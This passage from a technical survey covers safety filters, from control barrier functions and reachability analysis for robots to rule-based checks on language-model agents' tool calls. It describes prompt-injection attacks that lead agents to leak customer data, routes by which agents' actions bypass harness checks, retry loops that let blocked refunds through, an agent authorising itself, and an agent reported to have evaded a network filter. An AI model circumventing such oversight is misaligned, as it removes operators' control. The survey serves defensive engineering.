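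AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The latest confirmed save in that count was in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One survivor, a trainee from an allied country, had lost consciousness under high g-forces, as Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. For comparison, Edwards Air Force Base reports that 34 controllable F-16s crashed into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. A count of saves doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out needless interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent, but it does show that a simple override with a good model of its environment can work for years outside a laboratory.

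*Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates two drawbacks of plain switching on a simulated inverted pendulum, a 2 kg weight balanced on a 1 m rod. The rod may lean up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), but the motor is too weak to hold it still beyond about 9 degrees. The test commands alternated between full torque in each direction. The switching filter kept the rod within its limits, but near the boundary it switched rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. It also intervened more than necessary because its safe set covered only a small part of the permitted states.

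### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability addresses the size of the safe set by computing the largest one that exists. The builder first supplies a margin function ℓ(x), which is negative when state x is a failure and positive otherwise. For a vehicle, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. A program then solves for a value function V:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

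Here f(x, u) is the state that follows x after command u. V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have from x onward under the best possible commands. If V(x) is negative, failure is unavoidable. To allow for wind or modelling error, the program also lets an opponent choose the worst disturbance at each step, as in a safety game.

Nearly all of the computation happens before deployment. The program lays a grid over the state space, starts with V equal to ℓ and repeats the update until the values converge. While the system runs, the filter looks up V for the state that the proposed command would lead to. If that value is comfortably above zero, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the command that leads to the highest V.

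The grid also limits the method to about six variables. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A drone has at least twelve variables (position, orientation and the rates at which both change), which would need 10^24 points. Hess and colleagues list some remedies, such as splitting a system into smaller parts and using a finer grid only where it matters. They also point out that solving the equation numerically introduces errors, so the computed set is only approximately the largest safe one.

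### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the builder proposes a safe set instead of computing the largest one. The builder writes a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. The filter then requires every command u to satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive rate that the builder chooses. (The general form replaces αh with any continuous, increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) When h is large, the system may approach the boundary quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall any further.

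Many commands can satisfy the condition. At each step, the filter finds the one nearest to the policy's proposal by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) and the limits of the motors

Suppose a robot is 3 m from a wall and must stay at least 1 m away, and the policy commands its speed directly. The builder sets h to the distance minus 1 and α to 0.5 per second. At 3 m, h is 2. If the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5 × 2, or v ≤ 1. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. A proposal of 0.8 m/s would pass unchanged, as would any speed away from the wall. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 2 m from the wall and to zero at 1 m, so the robot slows smoothly and never crosses the 1 m line.

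This works only if the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that the policy commands acceleration and that the brakes can manage at most 4 m/s². At 4 m/s, the robot needs 4²/(2 × 4), or 2 m, to stop. If it is 2.5 m from the wall, h is still a healthy-looking 1.5, but even full braking will carry the robot to within 0.5 m of the wall. The old condition cannot prevent this, because the rate of change of h depends on the current speed, and no braking command can change that speed instantly. The barrier has to include the stopping distance:

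h = distance − 1 − v²/(2 × 4)

At 3 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the new h is exactly zero, so the filter demands full braking at once.

Hess and colleagues apply a barrier of this form, with α = 2 per second, to their vehicle with the 5 m/s² brakes. By their formula, the filter starts to slow the vehicle about 6.6 m from the obstacle instead of 3.6 m, so it brakes more gently and avoids the jolt of the switching filter. A passenger would probably prefer that, but the filter restricts the policy in states that were still safe.

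If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force usually does, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently at every control step. Finding h is harder. It has a simple formula for braking in a straight line, but not for a walking robot with a dozen motors. Hess and colleagues describe sum-of-squares programming, which can search for h automatically when the equations of motion are polynomials. Hand-written barriers tend to be cautious and rarely come close to the largest safe set.

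### Predictive safety filters

With a predictive safety filter, the builder only has to identify a small set of states that are certainly safe, such as standing still at a permitted distance from the wall, rather than describe the whole safe set in advance. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of commands that brings the system into this small set within a fixed time without breaking any constraint, and whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. It sends that first command and then plans again.

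In Hess and colleagues' version of the vehicle example, the only states the builder declares safe in advance are those where the vehicle is stopped or backing away short of the obstacle. The filter plans 30 steps of 0.05 seconds ahead, or 1.5 seconds. It lets the vehicle drive freely until the last moment and then brakes, much like the switching filter with the largest safe set, although nobody has computed that set. However, the horizon limits the vehicle's speed, because braking at 5 m/s² for 1.5 seconds sheds at most 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s the filter would find no acceptable plan, even with the obstacle 100 m away. A longer horizon removes this restriction but takes more computation.

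If the model is accurate, a filter that has found one plan will always have another at the next step, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and then remain in the final set. For the same reason, it can fall back on the old plan when the solver is late. But for nonlinear systems the search time can be unpredictable, and Hess and colleagues name worst-case computing time and solver reliability as the main practical difficulties.

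| | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Control barrier function | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before deployment | Solve for V on a grid over all states | Find h and prove that a permitted command always exists | Choose a small final safe set and a horizon |
| Work at each step | Look up V | Solve for one command | Solve for a whole plan |
| Guarantee if the model is right | Safe at all times, apart from grid errors | Safe at all times if h is valid | Safe at all times if planning starts from a feasible state |
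| Size of system | About six state variables | Larger, if someone can find h | Larger, if the solver can keep up |
| Computing time while running | Very short | Short | Longest, and hard to bound for nonlinear systems |
| Conservatism | Lowest | Often high when h is handmade | Falls as the horizon grows |

Builders can combine the methods. Hess and colleagues cite work that starts with a handmade barrier and uses reachability analysis to enlarge its safe set, although this brings back the grid problem.

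### Wrong models, noisy sensors and no safe command

All three guarantees, like a shield's proof, hold only if the model is accurate. Suppose the robot with the 4 m/s² brakes is 3 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, and a wet floor cuts its braking to 3 m/s². It now needs 2.67 m to stop instead of 2 m and ends up 0.33 m from the wall, even though the filter worked as designed.

A robust filter allows for the worst disturbance within a stated range. If the builder had assumed braking of 3 m/s² from the start, the robot would have begun to slow earlier and stopped in time, but on a dry floor it would keep more distance than it needs. The barrier condition also becomes stricter. If the first robot, whose policy commands its speed directly, may move up to 0.2 m/s faster toward the wall than commanded, the limit at 3 m drops from 1 m/s to 0.8 m/s. At the 1 m line, the filter has to command a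 retreat of 0.2 m/s to ensure the robot doesn't drift forward.

A probabilistic filter instead limits the chance of failure under an assumed distribution of disturbances. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where a rare failure does little harm, but are wary of it for self-driving cars. Such a filter allows some failures even when every assumption is correct, and the rarest situations, which have little effect on the calculated chance of failure, can be the most dangerous.

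Data can narrow the range of disturbances that a filter has to plan for. Wabersich and colleagues review methods that keep the engineers' equations and learn a correction from recorded motion. One popular method, Gaussian process regression, gives an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, which grows in conditions unlike the recorded ones. The filter can then be cautious only where data is scarce. However, the safety guarantee is no stronger than the error bound it relies on. If the bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, safety is guaranteed with only 95% confidence.

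Imprecise sensors cause the same problem here as for the water tank's shield. If the robot's distance reading can be off by 0.3 m, a reading of 3 m might mean a true distance of 2.7 m, which lowers the safe speed limit from 1 m/s to 0.85 m/s. The filter can again track every state consistent with the measurements or, as Hsu and colleagues add, a probability distribution over states. Many published guarantees omit this step. Hess and colleagues, for example, assume that the filter has exact information about the current state and about which states are harmful.

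Sometimes no command is safe. A person may step in front of the robot inside its stopping distance, which puts the system outside the safe set before the filter can act. Or two barriers may conflict, as when a wall ahead requires the robot to slow down and a cart behind requires it to keep moving. The optimisation then has no solution, and the solver returns an error instead of a command. The builder needs to decide beforehand what the motors do when this happens. They can brake as hard as possible, or the builder can let the solver violate the barrier condition at a heavy penalty, so that it returns the command that violates it least. Either may limit the damage, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

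### Filters learned inside a world model

For some failures, nobody can write the equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tried to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. There is no practical formula for how a soft bag and loose sweets move, and the camera can't see into the bag. They used a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the result of an action. It compresses each camera image into a latent, a set of numbers that represents the situation, and predicts the next latent from the current one and the action.

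They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. People labelled the images in which sweets had fallen out, and a classifier learned to recognise those failures from the latent. Its output served as the margin ℓ. The latent has far too many dimensions for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to approximate V and learn a fallback policy. They did this entirely within the world model's predictions, without any new spills. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would produce, 15 times a second, and switches to the fallback if V is too low.

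The reason to compute V is to get a warning before failure occurs. In a simulated task with two blocks that must not fall, V was already negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected failure at step 28, when they were down.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated driving problem with a known exact solution. The image-based fallback policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller could, and a similar learned policy with access to the true state did so from 246. In the block task, the filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. The safe success rate rose from 64% to 80%, because the filtered robot finished every run in which it didn't knock over a block. A competing filter, which estimated the risk of each action, cut violations to 22% only at a setting that left 70% of runs unfinished.

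On the real arm, they filtered a policy trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, which included no spills. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four it spilled only one sweet. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the difference is large. A more careful policy performed equally well with and without the filter. The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed on M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues say their system has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong.

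Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show one way the world model can fail. They trained it on recordings that never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. When asked to predict what would happen there, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so V overestimated safety. To fix this, they train several predictors and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure in its own right. The filter then steers away from situations where the model's predictions are unreliable, as well as from known dangers.

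Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out data, determines how much disagreement is too much. There are no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations, almost by definition, so the threshold is calibrated on familiar ones. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it fails to detect an unfamiliar danger.

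The original design also requires new training for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many possible rules, so a user can specify what to avoid at runtime by supplying an image of it.

A latent can also lose the information a filter needs. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings. They compared a filter that reads the world model's ordinary latent, one whose world model was also trained on safety labels, and one with a separate image encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

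| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's ordinary latent | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent of a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%.

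The filter on the ordinary latent did badly because that latent barely encoded the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. A better classifier on the ordinary latent could not fix this, because its inputs for the two scenes would still be almost identical.

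The filter met its overall error target, accepting about 2% of all dangerous actions, but it accepted 15% of those that involved the block. The overall rate was still low because walls caused most of the danger in the test data. The calibration used random actions, and a planner's proposals may be dangerous in different ways. The experiment covers one simulated maze and particular trained classifiers. A classifier that received the true positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder, so how the classifier is trained evidently matters too.

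### Safety filters in certification

A company that wants to sell a machine with a learned controller has to satisfy functional-safety standards, such as IEC 61508 for industry in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. These standards require evidence that risk is acceptably low, which testing alone can't easily provide. Hess and colleagues examine what a safety filter contributes, and they cite estimates that testing automated driving would take hundreds of millions of miles.

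The risk can be expressed as a product of four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, the probability that it leads to a critical event, the probability that no person or system can control that event, and the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. A safety filter mainly reduces the third factor. Suppose a controller behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, one case in ten becomes critical, half of the critical cases are uncontrollable, and a fifth of those cause severe harm. This gives one severe accident per 100,000 hours. If a filter cuts the uncontrollable share from a half to one in a hundred, the rate falls to one per five million hours.

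In theory, a perfect filter reduces the third factor to zero. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation, because it requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and exact measurements. They still find that filters fit the standards well. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, recommends a monitor that can switch from the learned component to a backup. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for logic that keeps the learned component within set limits. A safety filter does both, and its safe set gives an assessor something definite to check.

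Engineers who use a filter still have to define the conditions in which the machine may operate and list the hazards, and the filter does not protect against a hazard they left out. The machine must still detect when it is leaving those conditions and bring itself to a low-risk state. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing but say that nobody has measured by how much. Proving that a safe set is valid can take as much effort as validating the controller.

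The case for action filters rests on those with a mathematical proof, which so far exist mainly for systems with few variables and well-structured surroundings. A filter learned in a latent space handles more complex situations, but it also depends on training data, so an assessor would have to ask the same questions about its coverage and errors as about the policy it supervises.

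## Checking a language-model agent's tool calls against rules

An action filter for a language-model agent checks whether a proposed tool call breaks a written rule, which doesn't require equations of motion. Unlike a shield, it usually doesn't look ahead, so it blocks a call only if the call itself breaks a rule, given what has happened so far.

### One refund, from proposal to execution

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. Under the shop's policy, a refund above $200 needs a verified identity and a manager's approval. A customer writes that a $450 coffee machine arrived broken.

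The language model has no direct connection to the payment system. It writes a tool call, such as `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=450)`, and the surrounding program, often called the harness, reads it. Without a filter, the harness would run the tool immediately, add the result to the conversation and prompt the model for its next step. The filter checks the call after the harness reads it and before the tool runs, when the arguments are final and no money has moved.

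The rule's trigger determines when the filter applies it. Here the trigger is any call to `issue_refund`, so a call that only looks up an order passes without a check. When the trigger matches, the filter tests the rule's condition. The call contains the order number and the amount, but it can't prove who the customer is or that a manager approved the refund, so the filter also has to check stored state: earlier refunds on the order, the session's identity checks and the approval log.

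| What the filter finds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Refunds on this order, including this one, total $200 or less | Allow |
| The total is above $200 and nobody has verified the customer's identity | Block, and tell the agent to verify the customer first |
| The total is above $200, the identity is verified, and there is no approval | Hold the call and ask a manager |
| The total is above $200, the identity is verified, and a manager has approved this refund | Allow |

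The $450 call therefore fails at first. The agent uses another tool to send the customer a verification code, then proposes the refund again. This time the filter holds the call and shows a manager the order and the amount. When the manager approves, the harness runs the original call. A shop that doesn't want calls waiting for managers could replace the refund with a safer action, such as opening a case for later review, but the filter would then have to report the change to the agent.

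This rule is easy to get slightly wrong. If it checks the amount of each call instead of the total refunded on the order, three refunds of $150 all pass. The approval has to specify the order and the amount, or a manager's consent to one refund could release another. The identity check has to use the verification tool's own records, because agents sometimes make up the user details that authentication requires.

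The approval must also come from someone other than the agent. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) describe getting this wrong in their own simulated system, where an agent arranges medical evacuations and handles casualty records. The agent could use the tools for granting authority, so it could authorise itself to release a patient's record and then release it. They fixed this by storing who issued each authority and ignoring any that came from the agent.

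### Rules about a single call

*AgentSpec* (2025) structures its rules like the refund example. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates (tests that return true or false) and an enforcement action. The system is built on LangChain, a common agent framework, and hooks into the agent's loop.

Evaluating a finished rule is deterministic, so the same call and stored state always produce the same verdict. Writing the rule may not be deterministic, because users can have a language model generate the predicates instead of supplying them themselves. For a household robot that must not throw valuable things in the bin, the model receives a description of the robot's tools and surroundings and writes a Python function to detect the risk. That function may misjudge what is valuable, and it would repeat the same mistake whenever the same call and state recur.

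*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that *AgentSpec* prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, eliminated hazardous actions in tests with agents that control robots, and achieved full compliance in driving tests. Each rule took milliseconds to check.

Figures like these depend on how well the rules match the test cases. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used *AgentSpec* as a baseline, with three rules that covered destructive file deletion, sending data out through web requests and access to system files. But the paper studied failures such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal, which can happen without any of these actions, so the rules rarely applied.

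*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) describes several runtime controls, including Progent, which follows the principle of least privilege. The agent receives only the tools and argument values that its task requires. For example, the shop could let its agent look up any order and issue refunds up to $200, but not export the customer list. Progent can also narrow these privileges while the agent runs, but not widen them. It could withdraw the refund tool after the agent opens an attachment from a stranger, and nothing written in the attachment could restore it. Because a manager's approval widens what the agent may do, the builder would have to include it as a condition in the original rule.

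Progent's rules are symbolic tests on tool names and arguments, so checking them is deterministic too. Toyoda and colleagues cite one test in which Progent withstood attackers who adapted to the defence, and they believe it is the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. The test ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. It used a single attack template, so many other attacks remain untested.

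A filter that looks at one call at a time also can't check whether an earlier step authorized the call, and better rules can't fix this. Kekatos and colleagues built such a filter for their evacuation system. It could identify records that contained patient data but had no memory of earlier steps. Six of nine attacks succeeded, and the filter refused something in three of nine legitimate runs. When the authority for a release came two steps earlier, authorized and unauthorized releases look identical to the filter, so it has to block both or allow both.

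That result doesn't measure *AgentSpec*, whose predicates can read the preceding steps. Kekatos and colleagues wrote both the simple filter and the attacks, and they acknowledge that tests designed around a specification tend to favor it.

### Rules about history and the origin of data

FORGE, a system by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, makes the agent's history available to every rule. While the agent runs, FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph, and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. The refund policy takes two lines:

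```
Deny(a) :- RefundAboveLimit(a), not IdentityVerified(a).
Deny(a) :- RefundAboveLimit(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The first line means "deny action a if it is a refund above the limit and nobody has verified the customer's identity". A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action. If no rule applies, the system uses a default chosen by the builder. Datalog always reaches exactly one answer on a finite set of facts, so the verdict is deterministic. A builder can link a rule to a trained classifier, but then the classifier's errors carry over into the verdict.

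The graph is more useful when the danger comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a customer's message contains a planted instruction, and the agent responds by looking up another customer's address and emailing it to the sender. Each of these steps is an ordinary part of the agent's job. FORGE can mark an event as tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on another tainted event, and can mark events that carry private data in the same way. One rule then denies any outgoing email with both marks, however many steps separate the planted instruction from the email.

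Datalog treats any unrecorded fact as false. If the approval log loses an entry, the refund rule blocks a legitimate refund, which is inconvenient but safe. If the monitor fails to mark a message as untrusted, the email rule treats it as clean and allows the address to be sent. Palumbo and colleagues therefore count the software that records events and their links among the parts a user has to trust. They also assume that the policy matches what the user intended.

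On AgentDojo, FORGE allowed about as many successful attacks as information-flow control, an established method that tracks labels on data. The agent completed substantially more of its tasks with FORGE.

Recording the history is harder when the agent has a command line, because a command's text may not reveal what the command will do. *Tether*, which infers a command's effects from system calls, first runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system and holds any outgoing network request at a local proxy. If the rules permit everything the command did, *Tether* applies the changes to the real file system and sends the request; otherwise it discards both.

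*Tether*'s labels then follow the data from file to file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. *Tether* allows the first upload but denies the second, because the copy passed the "sensitive" label to the report.

System calls don't show which bytes ended up where, so if a script reads one file and later writes another, *Tether* gives the second file the first one's label, even if the contents are unrelated. This causes some false blocks. On two benchmarks of coding agents, the system blocked every attack within its scope and falsely blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The benchmarks contained 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones. These totals include runs outside the system's scope.

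The perfect score excludes cases involving databases and background services, whose effects *Tether* can't follow, although it can detect and block contact with them. It also excludes attacks that are wrong only in their meaning, such as paying a refund to the wrong customer, which needn't violate any rule about files or networks. Users can prove in Lean that their rules have an overall property, such as never allowing network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns system calls into actions, which was instead tested by fuzzing, which means running large numbers of generated test cases.

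Kekatos and colleagues ran three monitors side by side: one for where data and aircraft may go, one for the order and timing of steps, and one for what a text describes. Each monitor alone let seven of the nine attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. Under the strictest setting, all three together stopped every attack and refused none of the nine legitimate runs. In one attack, the cargo field of a medical flight's manifest looked harmless, but the free-text description mentioned ammunition. The text monitor detected this using a fixed list of words, so an attacker could evade it with different wording.

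### Letting another model judge

Code can't check some conditions the shop might care about, such as whether the customer really asked for a refund or whether a scratch counts as damage. One solution is to use a second language model to check them.

GuardAgent turns a user's written safety requirements into program code and runs the code against another agent's actions. ShieldAgent extracts checkable rules from policy documents and evaluates sequences of actions against them. GuardAgent's code runs deterministically, but the language model that writes it might produce different code for the same requirement another time. If ShieldAgent's model misreads or overlooks a rule in a document, the error affects every later verdict.

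It is hard to say which design works best. Kekatos and colleagues say no shared benchmark exists for obligations that combine place, time and meaning. They left Progent and GuardAgent out of their comparison because those systems check a different interface.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system, JevAct, that divides the checks by type of evidence. Ordinary code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates, amounts and counts. A separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation and gives a probability for each answer. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. For the refund, code would check the total and the approval, and the model would judge whether the customer had asked for the money.

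If a call fails, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its proposal up to twice. JevAct executes the second revision without checking it. This keeps a mistaken judge from blocking the agent indefinitely, and it may suit an assistant whose errors do little harm. Under the shop's policy, however, an agent that proposed the $450 refund three times would succeed on the third attempt. A builder who wants the limit to hold would need to make the code's rejections final and allow retries only when the model rejects a call.

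On 50 airline-booking tasks, JevAct raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts for four of six agents and lowered it for two. On telephone-support tasks, all eight agents improved, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. These figures measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. Agents mostly failed the telephone tasks by giving up too early, and JevAct included a check for that. However, a judge's questions can transfer poorly to other tasks. In preliminary tests on the airline tasks, the same check objected to 26% of hand-offs in episodes that the agent had otherwise solved, so JevAct did not use it there.

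| System | What its rules can refer to | Where a language model can introduce errors |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec* | The proposed call and earlier steps | Writing the predicates, if a person doesn't |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | Not in the check itself |
| FORGE | All recorded events and their links | Translating the policy, if a person doesn't |
| *Tether* | Observed effects and labels on data | Not in the check itself |
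| GuardAgent | The user's requirements and the agent's actions | Writing the checking code |
| ShieldAgent | Policy documents and sequences of actions | Extracting the rules |
| JevAct | Tool records and the conversation | Compiling the checks and answering the questions |

### Translating a policy into rules

The people who know a company's policy rarely write Datalog, so developers may want a language model to translate the policy into rules. However, a deterministic filter enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one.

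In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how well models do a similar job. They asked models to translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL, a formal language that planning software reads. The same problem can have many correct translations, so they wrote an algorithm that decides whether two versions describe the same problem, and used it to compare each model's answer with a known correct one.

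GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and planning software could solve 94.4% of its translations, but only 24.8% described the problem it had been given. A smaller model with extra training on the task had the highest share of translations that described the given problem, at 34.2%. The review by Dantas and colleagues cites this range as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck for the whole field.

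Roughly 70% of GPT-4o's translations were therefore valid and solvable but wrong. A builder who checked only that the output ran would have accepted nearly all the translations. In many cases, models ignored the definitions in the prompt and used a more familiar version of the same planning domain. Models also had more trouble with summaries, such as "all blocks are in a single tower", than with lists of individual facts, and company policies usually read more like summaries.

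These percentages don't apply directly to action filters, because the models are two years old, current ones probably do better, and a planning problem with dozens of facts is longer than most safety rules. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain. But they find the same pattern for temporal logic, which shield builders use to write specifications. Models get the grammar right more than 90% of the time but get the meaning right much less often.

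The refund policy is short, and a translation can still go wrong. Suppose a model writes the two denials as one:

```
Deny(a) :- RefundAboveLimit(a), not IdentityVerified(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This rule denies a large refund only if both the identity check and the manager's approval are missing. It therefore allows a refund to an unverified person with approval, or to a verified customer without it. The rule runs without errors and passes the two most obvious tests, a refund with both requirements met and a refund with neither. Only a test with exactly one requirement met reveals the mistake.

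Dantas and colleagues describe two ways to reduce such errors: having the model ask the user about ambiguous requirements, and splitting a long requirement into simpler parts. Neither eliminates them. For JevAct, telling the translating model that a condition nobody has discussed doesn't count as ruled out made a noticeable difference. Without that instruction, the check for a roaming problem treated the customer as "not travelling" when the agent had never asked.

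Generated test cases can reveal mistakes that a rule's author didn't think of. Kekatos and colleagues first tested their rules on handwritten scenarios, and every test passed. When they randomised the details, the filter refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind because two parts of the system looked up the same authority under different names. The handwritten attack that used this kind of request included no authority, so both lookups failed and the mismatch stayed hidden.

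Showing a shop manager a table of example refunds with the filter's verdicts may work better than showing the rule itself. A manager who can't read Datalog can still notice that the filter approved a $450 refund to a stranger.

### Actions that never reach the filter

Even a correct rule applies only to the calls that pass through the filter. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and identify which of these paths each type of deployment checks. They consider eight deployments, including one with no control, and the table shows four of them. A gateway is a separate program that relays traffic between the harness and its tool servers (the programs that provide the tools), and the kernel is the core of the operating system.

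| Path | Gateway for remote tools only | Gateway for all tool servers, other network access blocked | Check inside the harness | Check in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that runs within the harness and affects only its memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness's own code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program started by the harness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Prevented | No | Yes |
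| Request through another local program | No | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over the web protocol HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through standard input and output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server by another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls another tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
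| Job handed to a scheduler or background service | No | No | No | Depends |
| Program that keeps running after the call ends | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Tool-server request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

If the shop's agent also has a command line and can read the payment system's password, it can issue the refund over a direct network connection, bypassing the harness's check on `issue_refund`. The simplest remedy is to keep the password where only the approved refund tool can use it. Blocking other network access also helps but can fail. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its agents had got past a network filter.

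Most of the table is analysis rather than measurement. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the paths, using 15 actions. They replayed these actions without a language model in each deployment, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A check inside the harness covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. Adding a gateway in front of the harness gave more detail about some calls but covered no additional actions.

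The kernel check covered far fewer actions than it could in theory. ActPlane, the product Toyoda and colleagues tested, checked seven of the 15 actions and blocked one of those seven. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it didn't monitor. By these counts, a harness check and ActPlane together would cover 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers in this way, though they didn't test the two together. ActPlane could not replace the harness check, because the kernel can register a file path or a network address but not a refund. Gateways are the largest group among the systems they classified, although gateways cover the fewest paths.

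A filter can also fail to block forbidden actions that pass through it. Kekatos and colleagues had a rule that kept patient records out of certain locations, but three of their tools could put a record there without triggering the rule. An agent could copy the record instead of moving it, or open the forbidden channel first and create the record afterwards. They found the three gaps by accident, one of them when an agent happened to use it. They then wrote a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden location with every tool that can place one, and that fails unless the filter refuses. The shop would need a similar test for every tool that gives a customer something of value, since store credit, gift cards and replacement orders can all substitute for a refund.

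When a workflow's steps are fixed in advance, software can look for missing checks before the workflow runs. AgentProof, a system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, examined 18 agent workflows, and 55% failed a rule about human checkpoints. This approach doesn't work for an agent that decides its next step as it goes.

### What refusals cost

The main drawback of a filter is the calls it refuses, since the time it takes to check a rule is rarely a concern. The three monitors of Kekatos and colleagues took about five microseconds per event, far less time than a language model takes to write one tool call.

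In a small experiment, Kekatos and colleagues had a language model plan the evacuations, with 12 episodes in each condition. When they planted a malicious instruction, the agent reached a forbidden state in six of 12 episodes without the filter and in none with it. The filter refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode. In episodes without a planted instruction, it refused an average of 4.6, although the unfiltered agent had reached a forbidden state in only one of 12. The filter therefore interfered mostly with work that would have caused no violation.

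The agent could often find another way to complete a task after a call was refused, so a refusal did not necessarily mean the task failed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a more capable one might propose fewer bad calls. Zero violations in 12 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 24%.

A larger test replaced the model with a simple scripted planner that had no access to the rules and always tried the fastest option first. Over 400 episodes, the filter cut the share of episodes with a violation from 77% to zero and the share with a successful delivery from 100% to 85%. The planner had at least one call refused in 308 episodes and still found a compliant solution in 248 of them. The median number of extra tool calls was two.

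It abandoned the other 60 because it couldn't reach a permitted hospital. The experiment contained 79 episodes with no compliant route. In the remaining 19, the record probably held no patient data, so the rules on sharing it didn't apply. When there is no compliant route, failure is the correct result. Likewise, when a shop's customer can't prove who they are, no sequence of calls should lead to the refund. The filter's message ought to make that clear, or the agent may keep trying or look for a way around the rule.

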